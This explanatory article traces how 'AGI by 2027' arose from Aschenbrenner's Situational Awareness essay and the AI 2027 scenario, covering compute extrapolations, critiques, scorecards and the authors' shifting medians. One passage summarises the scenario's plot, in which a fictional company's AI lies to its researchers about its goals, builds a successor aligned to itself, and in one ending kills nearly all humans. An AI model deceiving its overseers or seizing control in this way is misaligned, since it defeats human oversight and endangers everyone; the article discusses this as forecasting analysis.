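# AGI by 2027: how a forecast year from an essay and a scenario became a fixed date

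## What does "AGI by 2027" mean, and who named the date?

"AGI by 2027" is shorthand for the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2027. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, though forecasters define it differently. Two works spread the date: an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner put online in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and both said the date could be wrong.

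Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* relates his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, which has five chapters and 165 pages, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The 2027 claim comes in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he extends the trends behind OpenAI's earlier models to the end of 2027.

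*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Of the co-authors, Eli Lifland held first place on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing degrees in computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that has continued to revise its forecasts in public.

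The main dates are these:

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
- April 2025: Kokotajlo and his co-authors publish *AI 2027*.
- November 2025: Kokotajlo gives his date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and the authors add a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year.
- January 2026: in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project corrects press reports about its later dates.
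- November 2026: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, return to 2027 as the likely year for AI that can replace human AI researchers, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

### What is supposed to arrive

The last of those entries concerns AI researchers rather than all cognitive work. Aschenbrenner defines AGI narrowly, as a system that "could fully automate my or my friends' job", meaning the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He allows that robotics might take longer, and that regulation or social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. Yet in the same chapter he writes that 2027 systems will be able to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, adopted the broad version, describing the predicted AGI as technology that does complex knowledge work at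 or above human level.

Aschenbrenner connects the narrow claim to the broad one with an argument about speed. He reasons that once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers will quickly remove the remaining obstacles to automating the rest of the economy's cognitive work. If he is right, the two events would happen close together. But a reader who thinks those obstacles will take years to remove, for instance because they require data from hospitals or courtrooms, could agree with him about the automated researcher and still reject "AGI by 2027" in the ordinary sense.

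The *AI 2027* authors avoid some of this trouble by forecasting separate milestones. Four of them recur:

- Superhuman coder (SC). AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines it partly by cost: with 5 percent of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Those agents would do the coding work of AI research better and faster than the best engineers.
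- Automated Coder (AC), which took the place of SC in the later forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, place it at the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Here the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
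- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and this is what they mean when they write "AGI".

SC and AC concern only programming. A system could pass either test and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, which SAR requires, or at the work of a lawyer or chemist, which TED-AI requires. Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI is closest to SAR. So the two works that made 2027 famous use "AGI" differently, and the scenario's definition is stricter.

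Forecasters who agree on the evidence can still give dates a year or more apart if they choose different milestones. In April 2025 Lifland put even odds on a superhuman coder by 2030, then added one year to get his date for AGI, as he explains in the AI Futures Project's clarification. He could truthfully have given either year to a journalist who asked when "it" would happen. Forecasters also disagree about how far apart the milestones are. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's even-odds dates for AC and TED-AI were about one year apart, and Lifland's were about three. In the November 2026 update, which brought 2027 back, all the authors think SAR will likely arrive that year, but they give TED-AI, their own definition of AGI, only a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

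The word "by" adds a smaller ambiguity. Aschenbrenner counts through the end of 2027, so someone who takes "by 2027" to mean "before 2027 begins" sets the deadline a year earlier than he does.

### The most likely year and the even-odds date

Even once the event is defined, a forecaster who answers "2027" may mean either the mode or the median of their forecast, and the two can be far apart. The forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100 percent over all the dates on which the event might happen. The mode is the year with the largest share. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened.

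| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 15% | 50% |
| 2029 | 10% | 60% |
| 2030 | 8% | 68% |
| All later years | 32% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year gets as much as 20 percent. But this forecaster gives only a 35 percent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, and her median falls at the end of 2028. She can consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year and that AGI probably won't arrive by the end of it. A listener who hears only the first statement will wrongly conclude that she expects AGI by then.

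The mode and the median also change differently as time passes. Suppose that 2025 and 2026 go by without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else. She removes the 15 percent she had given to those years and scales up the remaining 85 to total 100. The mode is still 2027, now with about 24 percent, but the median moves from the end of 2028 to the autumn of 2029. It moves because the earlier years have been ruled out, not because anything has gone wrong with AI progress. Part of any "delay" in a real forecaster's median may have the same cause.

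The 32 percent on later years forms a long right tail, which nearly all AGI forecasts have. One reason is that AGI cannot arrive in the past, so it can arrive only a few years before the predicted date but any number of years after it. As a real example, the *Timelines Forecast* published with the scenario lists a median of 2030 for SC, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. That range extends four years before the median and more than twenty after it.

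Aschenbrenner gives another reason in an addendum to his first chapter. He argues that people should be uncertain about how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) AGI needs, rather than directly about the year. He measures effective compute in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten, and expects about five in the four years after GPT-4. At that pace, if AGI needed two more OOMs than estimated, it would arrive only about a year and a half later. But he expects the pace to fall sharply after the early 2030s, once companies have reached the limit of what they can spend and have used up the one-time gains from specialised chips. For comparison, he cites Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, which at its fastest gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. At that rate, the same error would mean a delay of 13 to 20 years. The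 AI Futures Project gave much the same explanation to a reader on its blog, saying that growth in computing power and human research labour slows further out, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

The chance of AGI arriving in a given year is therefore highest in the near term, but a large share of the total probability falls much later. Aschenbrenner drew the same conclusion, writing that people "can reasonably disagree on the median time to AGI" but that the modal year should fall later this decade.

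### What the heads of the companies said

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named the same years in his own writing for what he calls "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic defines this as AI that matches or exceeds the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every interface a person has for digital work, can work autonomously for hours, days or even weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

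Amodei's confidence varied more than his dates did. In an essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that such AI "could come as early as 2026" but that it could also take much longer. He was firmer in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and his case for urgency relied on that date. A few weeks later, Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI Action Summit used weaker wording for the same years, "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

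In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post about the submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", citing *Machines of Loving Grace*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by a researcher at an AI safety organisation, points out that Amodei had not said anything that strong in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The blog post dropped the "could" and narrowed 2027 to early 2027, so anyone who quotes it as Anthropic's forecast is quoting a stronger claim than the one in the submission.

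Redwood Research's author took "we expect" to imply a probability above 50 percent and "could" to imply perhaps more than 25 percent, and settled on about 50 percent as a working assumption. His own estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 was around 6 percent. He also compared the definition of powerful AI with the milestones in *AI 2027* and placed it somewhat above the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), at a level the scenario reaches in September 2027. Read literally, the blog post therefore put powerful AI about half a year earlier than the scenario did. The submission contains one unhedged sentence, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", but that allows for any date until January 2029.

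In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei still strongly believed the country of geniuses was a year or two away. In an essay that year, he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, hold "for only a year or two longer".

The other chief executives gave forecasts close to his, but they did not name 2027. A former OpenAI board member collected their statements in 2025 testimony to Congress for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "probably three to five years away", or about 2028 to 2030. OpenAI later gave March 2028 as its goal for an automated AI researcher, and Jakub Pachocki, who presented the goal, warned that the company "absolutely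 may be quite wrong" about such dates.

These statements are independent of the two works in that each man was giving his own view and knew about unreleased models that outsiders did not. They are weaker as separate confirmations, because all of these forecasters were looking at the same scaling trends, and the executives had products to sell and policies to promote. The two works also cite the executives. Aschenbrenner quotes Amodei for reassurance that a shortage of training data will not stop progress, and *AI 2027* opens with the chief executives' predictions of AGI within five years.

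## How did the essay Situational Awareness arrive at 2027?

Aschenbrenner reached 2027 by extrapolation. In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates how much OpenAI scaled up its models between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He then extends the underlying trends to the end of 2027 and concludes that they allow a second jump of about the same size. In his view, the first jump took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. A second would take it to the level of PhDs and other experts, which he thinks could well be enough to do an AI researcher's job.

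### Counting the orders of magnitude

On Aschenbrenner's scale of effective compute, a threefold gain counts as about half an order of magnitude (OOM). OOMs add, so 2 OOMs of extra computation plus 1 OOM of better algorithms make 3 OOMs, or a factor of 1,000.

Aschenbrenner uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, or about 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He thinks better algorithms added another 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6. His evidence for the algorithmic gain is thinner, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He infers part of it from prices, since GPT-4 cost customers about as much at release as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable.

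For the years after GPT-4, Situational Awareness relies on two long-run trends, each worth about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. The first is the computation used to train frontier models, which had grown at that rate for a decade and a half. The second is the improvement in algorithms. The best data on it come from image recognition, where the computation needed to reach a given score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Over four years, each trend adds about 2 OOMs.

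| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 ("very likely") to 3 ("plausible") |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The two trends add up to 4 OOMs, which is less than the lowest estimate of the earlier jump. Aschenbrenner's best guess of about 5 requires one more. Two OOMs of computation would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, which he considers very likely by the end of 2027. A third would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls only plausible, though he mentions a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning one. Algorithmic gains at the top of his range would also close the gap. Either way, the claim that the second jump will match the first depends on an input he rated as less certain.

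The shortfall arises because the earlier period included a jump that nobody could repeat from GPT-4's starting point. OpenAI added about 2 OOMs of computation between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in a single year, by moving from a small experiment to a whole data centre. However, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the "four years" to the end of 2027 are closer to five, and at 1 OOM a year they would yield about 4.8 OOMs.

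At the bottom of his range, 3 orders of magnitude, the second jump would be at most two-thirds as large as the first. He doesn't say what a model could do after a jump of that size.

### From chatbot to coworker

More effective compute makes a chatbot smarter, but that isn't enough for it to do an employee's job, so Aschenbrenner adds a third kind of progress. He calls it "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. An early example is chain-of-thought prompting, which lets a model work through a problem in steps instead of answering immediately. He also cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On its set of tasks for agents, the basic GPT-4 model succeeded 5 percent of the time. Further training raised this to 20 percent by the time of release, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised it to nearly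 40 percent.

Situational Awareness predicts that models will change in three ways by 2027. They will take in a company's documents and conversations, as a new employee does in the first month. They will use a computer the way a person does, including for email and video calls. And they will work on a problem for much longer.

He quantifies the last of these. GPT-4 could think coherently for hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That is a few minutes of work for a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would be months of work, an increase of about 4 OOMs in the computation spent on a single problem. He then cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved the same way, he reasons, 4 OOMs of extra thinking might be worth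 3 OOMs of training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

That is a big "if", since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner. Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his total of 3 to 6 OOMs, saying only that its effect has been roughly as large as that of the other two. But his conclusion depends on it. He writes that if unhobbling falls short, the result will be "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers", and an expert chatbot wouldn't meet his definition of AGI.

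### How sure was he?

Aschenbrenner's wording changes through the chapter. He opens by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A little later, he writes that another jump "very well could take us to AGI". Near the end he writes, without qualification, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and a few lines later, "the error bars are large". He notes that the companies might run out of data, unhobbling might disappoint, or the trends might break, but also that an unexpected breakthrough could bring AGI sooner. He finishes by asking readers to take the possibility of AGI by 2027 "extremely seriously".

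These sentences don't all make the same claim. Someone who gave AGI by 2027 a 25 percent chance could agree with the first and the last, but not with the claim that the world is "on course" for it. The chapter gives ranges for the inputs but no probability for the year, so a reader can't tell which sentence comes closest to his forecast.

Aschenbrenner (2024) is bolder in the essay's introduction, stating flatly that AI will outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and that superintelligence will exist by the end of the decade. He then concedes that it "remains to be seen" whether he and those who think like him are right. Kannegieter, who wrote one of the first detailed critiques, objected to the essay leading with definite claims and adding the caveats afterward.

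Aschenbrenner gave a somewhat later date in a podcast interview released on the same day as the essay, Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The episode's subtitle includes "2027 AGI", but he told Patel that models would be as smart as the smartest experts "by 2027-2028". His best guess for "true AGI" was a model trained on a cluster drawing 10 gigawatts, more power than most US states use. When Patel suggested that such a cluster would exist in 2027, Aschenbrenner corrected him: "2028 is 10 GW. Maybe it'll be pulled forward." He estimated that it would cost a couple of hundred billion dollars, which makes it roughly the cluster his calculation requires for the fifth OOM. So when the essay was published, he considered 2027 plausible, but his best guess was arguably 2028.

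In the chapter's addendum, Aschenbrenner expects more than 10 orders of magnitude of progress in the 2020s, mostly from gains that can happen only once. If these don't produce AGI within five to ten years, he writes, it may be a long way off. This is a decent argument for concentrating probability on the next several years, but it gives no particular reason to prefer 2027 to 2028 or 2029.

### The weak steps, and what has happened to them

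The step from OOMs to school ages is the least rigorous part of the chapter. Nobody has measured a relationship between effective compute and a person's stage of education. Aschenbrenner chose the labels by looking at what each model could do. He admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed", but then uses it to predict what the next jump will bring. He also gives a rate of progress, about three times the speed of child development. Taken literally, this means that a model at the level of a high-school student would advance by about 12 to 14 years of human development in four or five years, reaching the level of a person of about 30 with a doctorate.

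Kannegieter replied that a competent high-school student could do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, and could be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief. Putting people and models on one axis, he argued, hides the differences that matter most for replacing a worker. The evidence since then partly supports both men. Models advanced through the academic levels about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. The newsletter AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) concluded that his prediction about college graduates had "absolutely" come true for homework and exams, citing gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the biggest surprise. But in the same month, in autumn 2025, its author found that agents given tasks on the open internet mostly failed. A person who can win an Olympiad medal can also book a flight, but a model's academic level was a poor guide to which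 jobs it could do.

Kannegieter claimed more about reasoning than his evidence supported. He wrote that large language models "can't reason" and only match patterns in their training data. As evidence, he cited GPT-4's score of under 10 percent on arithmetic problems once the numbers reached five digits, and the best model's score of 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, where humans averaged 84. He doubted that scale and effort would fix this, but within a year a new training method had fixed much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent with no extra pre-training. The method was close to the unhobbling that Aschenbrenner had described. Models have solved new problems, whether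 or not their process counts as reasoning. By November 2026, a New Yorker profile, which Prajan (2026) quotes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks among the predictions that had come true.

Kannegieter's criticism about data was stronger. Aschenbrenner concedes that training data is running short. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, perhaps half of a large public copy of the web once duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point, and without a new method, he writes, "we'd plateau". He is still optimistic, arguing that people in the industry are confident, that companies will spend billions on the problem, and that deep learning has overcome every earlier obstacle. He also cites AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. Kannegieter answered that the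 first three arguments rest on faith in researchers, and that the comparison with AlphaGo fails because most work, unlike Go, has no clear winner.

Later events fit both accounts. Making base models bigger did bring smaller returns. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed many users, and AGI Friday judged that the extra year was proving Aschenbrenner wrong about base models. Epoch AI attributed the disappointment to a shift of computation from initial training to later stages, and expected the old trend to resume. Reinforcement learning got companies past the obstacle. It worked soonest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, as Kannegieter's point about rewards would suggest. But programming is also a large part of AI research, so the method worked early in the field that matters most to the 2027 forecast, which counts against his conclusion.

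He also complained that the word "hallucination", the term for a model's confident fabrications, appears only once in 165 pages. An agent that makes up even a few results and then builds on them would soon be useless for research. Later evidence on this problem is indirect. According to figures in a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to investors in November 2026, Anthropic's agents now work 19 hours for each hour a human researcher works, and its engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026) reported the figures in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. Anthropic would hardly use agents on that scale if fabrication made their work worthless. But the figures measure the volume of work, not how much checking the engineers still have to do.

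The last step is from a very capable model to one that does the whole job. Aschenbrenner describes AI research as reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Kannegieter objected that each of these takes judgment about unfamiliar situations, and that a model given a browser or a longer memory still won't know which sources to trust or which questions to ask. He cited a survey in which AI researchers did not put even odds on automating their own work until about 2060. That date now looks much too late. His distinction between having tools and having judgment has held up better, because the most impressive results come from well-specified tasks, and choosing the task is part of a researcher's job.

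### How the inputs have fared

Some of the argument is easier to check, because Aschenbrenner put numbers on it. Nathan Delisle of the University of Chicago compared the essay's forecasts with public data in *A One-Year Retrospective* (June 2025) and concluded that they "mostly check out". He measured the chip clusters in units of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when Aschenbrenner wrote the essay.

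| Input | Forecast | What Delisle found by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 0.5 OOM a year | xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an OOM ahead; recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to half an OOM behind |
| Algorithms | 0.5 OOM a year | About 0.55, plausibly 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOM a year, on Delisle's reading | About 0.56, plausibly 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 H100s | 100,000 to 150,000 |
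| Investment in 2025 | About $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI revenue | $10 billion a year by early 2025 | Reached, but later growth several months behind |

The rows on investment and clusters are the most reliable, since companies announce what they build. The rows on algorithms and unhobbling are much less reliable. Delisle calculated the algorithmic gain by multiplying the savings researchers had claimed for individual techniques, but nobody outside the companies knows which of those techniques they use or how far the savings overlap. For unhobbling, he converted test scores into equivalent computation, although the chapter gives no yearly figure to compare with the result. He called the work "inherently noisy". His central estimates are close to half an OOM a year, but a true rate half as fast would also fit his ranges. The audit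 also covers only inputs, so it doesn't show whether 5 OOMs are enough for AGI.

Scorecards from 2026 also covered the essay's conclusions. Edison's *A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three predictions as on track in June: the growth of effective compute, the surge in investment, and models that outpace college graduates. For the last, Edison cited GPT-5.4's score of about 83 percent on a test built from professional tasks. He marked one prediction wrong, Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fade, because the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. He left AGI by 2027 "open" because nobody had yet demonstrated AI doing research from start to finish without people. He will mark it wrong on January 1, 2028, if no system has automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering, but he was still asking readers to help him define "meaningful".

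Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, another scorecard from that spring, found the counting of OOMs "unusually well calibrated" and Aschenbrenner's political forecasts much less so.

Edison, who also maintains a website devoted to the scorecard, disclosed that AI had probably generated more than 30 percent of his text and that Anthropic's Claude had gathered the evidence behind each verdict. He drew on a March 2026 evaluation by Jamie Harris, in which Claude did most of the analysis. The verdicts may still be right, but they rely on the same public reports and partly on one another, so three favourable scorecards are weaker evidence than three independent audits would be.

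They also became outdated quickly. Harris and Edison both counted revenue among the clearest shortfalls, because Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest estimate that March was $60 billion. But his forecast was off by months, since Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year by October, according to the investor letter.

### What he has forecast since

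In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, after his fund had lost 65 percent in a single quarter, Aschenbrenner still expected an automated AI researcher by the end of 2027. He now also expects superintelligence in 2028, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, whereas the essay had said only the end of the decade. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 percent by November, with a superhuman AI researcher following at the end of the year. That is more than he forecast in 2024, when he predicted only a system that could do an AI researcher's job.

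The reasoning behind the date has changed. He still counts orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he believes the old trends held, with effective compute growing about tenfold a year and hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three. But he now thinks AI has begun to speed up AI research, so that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. At that rate, algorithms would add 1 to 1.5 OOMs a year and hardware another 0.5, for a total of 1.5 to 2 OOMs, up from 1. This matches his estimate that overall progress is running at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace.

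He expects more progress in 2027. 晓静 reported that the letter gives a range of two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. This is the closest he has come to giving a probability distribution, and it covers how much progress the year will bring, not when AGI will arrive. Three years' worth would be about 3 OOMs. Unless hardware also speeds up, algorithmic progress would have to supply 2.5 of them, five times its old rate.

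In 2024 Aschenbrenner could say that his forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". His new forecast requires progress to speed up sharply within a year. The audits of the essay offer little support for that, because they tested whether the earlier trends had continued. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, mostly thanks to help from AI. This newer evidence supports a speed-up to about double the earlier rate, but not yet to triple or more. According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the letter that he assumed the curve behind his dates for Claude and did not fit it to data.

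He also has more at stake than he did as an essayist. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, and his wife is chief of staff to its chief executive, Amodei. Those ties may let him see the company's progress better than most outsiders can, but they also give him reasons to want investors to believe in it.

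## Why was the AI 2027 scenario set in 2027 when its authors' medians were later?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors set *AI 2027* in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began writing in early 2024. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028. By then they had nearly finished the draft, and they decided that shifting the whole story by a year would take too much work. The other authors' medians were later still, but they all thought 2027 was plausible, and most thought it was close to the most likely year.

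### What happens in the story

The scenario starts in mid-2025, with AI agents that are useful but unreliable. By early 2026, the fictional company OpenBrain is using AI to make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as its researchers could alone. The authors call this speedup the AI R&D progress multiplier, and most of the plot follows from its growth during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* puts the multiplier at 4 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year.

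The multiplier of 4 applies only to algorithms. The authors credit about half of past progress to extra computing power, so they estimate that overall progress only roughly doubles. But OpenBrain already has about 50,000 automated coders. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, the company uses 6 percent of its computing budget to run about 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed, and each coder uses about four copies.

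Early in 2027, China steals the previous model, Agent-2, and stays only a few months behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying about research that could have exposed its real goals. An employee quits and leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Its AI designs a successor that shares the AI's goals, and the US government, fearing China, deploys the successor throughout the military and the administration. In 2028 robots begin building more robots. By 2030 the AI can survive without people, and it kills nearly all of them with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. Its superintelligence turns out to be safe, but a small committee of executives and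 officials controls it and gains power over everyone else.

Lifland explained the second ending in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research. The team wanted to show what success might involve, and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They tried to write a version in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. They took no similar precaution against looking overconfident about the date, since both endings branch off from the same 2027.

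### How one author's dates came to govern it

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. The team had a complete draft by December 2024 and revised it in response to comments until publication.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, according to the PDF edition. Starting from the present, they asked "what would happen next", wrote that, and asked again until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started over "many times". This method produces a detailed story but doesn't determine how fast events should happen, so they used Kokotajlo's forecast. He was the lead author, and the team meant the scenario to represent his view because they thought one person with the final say would do better than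 a committee. One co-author later wrote that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's, but that he hadn't really considered it because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was in charge.

As Lifland remembers it, Kokotajlo had two main reasons for 2027. First, AI in early 2024 was already very good at most things except long tasks that require an agent to notice its mistakes, change its approach and keep going. Companies had done little training aimed at that skill, so increasing it by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. Second, on every benchmark he could find, AI would reach the top score by the end of 2027, or perhaps even 2026, if the trend continued.

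The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a top score on every existing test may mean that AGI is close, or just that the tests are too easy. Kokotajlo came to give this problem more weight. In February 2025 he said he had moved his median to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated separately how long AI would take to go from topping a benchmark to doing the real job. He added that the slowdown in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had probably made him more willing to believe their argument.

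The date didn't come from the formal timelines model that the team published with the scenario. Lifland said that the forecasts of computing power and the team's best guess about what goals the AI would have went almost directly into the story, whereas the work on timelines came later and mostly explained reasoning that the authors already had. Kokotajlo has said that they would have rewritten the story if the model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

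### What the authors believed before publication

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's medians for AGI.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2020 | 2050, then 2030 from November | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
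| April 2025 | 2028 (since February) | 2031 |

The earliest figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. He never named 2070, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of a median that might fit that forecast. The 2030 figure from November 2020 is the year by which he gave about even odds of a different event, "the point of no return". He could have expected that point to come before AGI, so part of the 20-year drop in 2020 may come from the change of question.

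The later figures are better documented, and they show how much the two main authors disagreed. When Lifland began the first draft, his median was 2038, eleven years after the story's date. By April 2025 his median had moved seven years earlier, to 2031, and Kokotajlo's had moved one year later, to 2028. Lifland attributes his change to early versions of the timelines model and better-than-expected results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. He also thinks his shift to 2035 in mid-2024 was at least partly due to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which gives some support to the suspicion that the team simply deferred to its leader.

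The authors' medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and every author gave the year at least 10 percent. So even the author with the earliest median thought AGI would probably not exist by the end of 2027.

### What readers could find out at the time

The authors disclosed in April 2025 that their medians were later than 2027, but they did so in a footnote. In the site's first footnote, attached to the sentence that introduces the scenario, they wrote that their median date was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story showed "something like our mode". They gave no years there, so readers had to follow a link to the timelines forecast to find them. The foreword of the PDF edition has no such footnote, but it calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by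 the end of the decade, a looser claim than the title suggests.

Alexander was much more open in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, he explained, but they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed, with about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast. Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2027 twice that probability. Kokotajlo also says he explained the difference between his median and his mode to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* in his first interview about the scenario.

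Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't hide their medians, but they also wrote in the foreword that the scenario "represents our best guess" and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy". A reader could reasonably assume that the best guess included the date.

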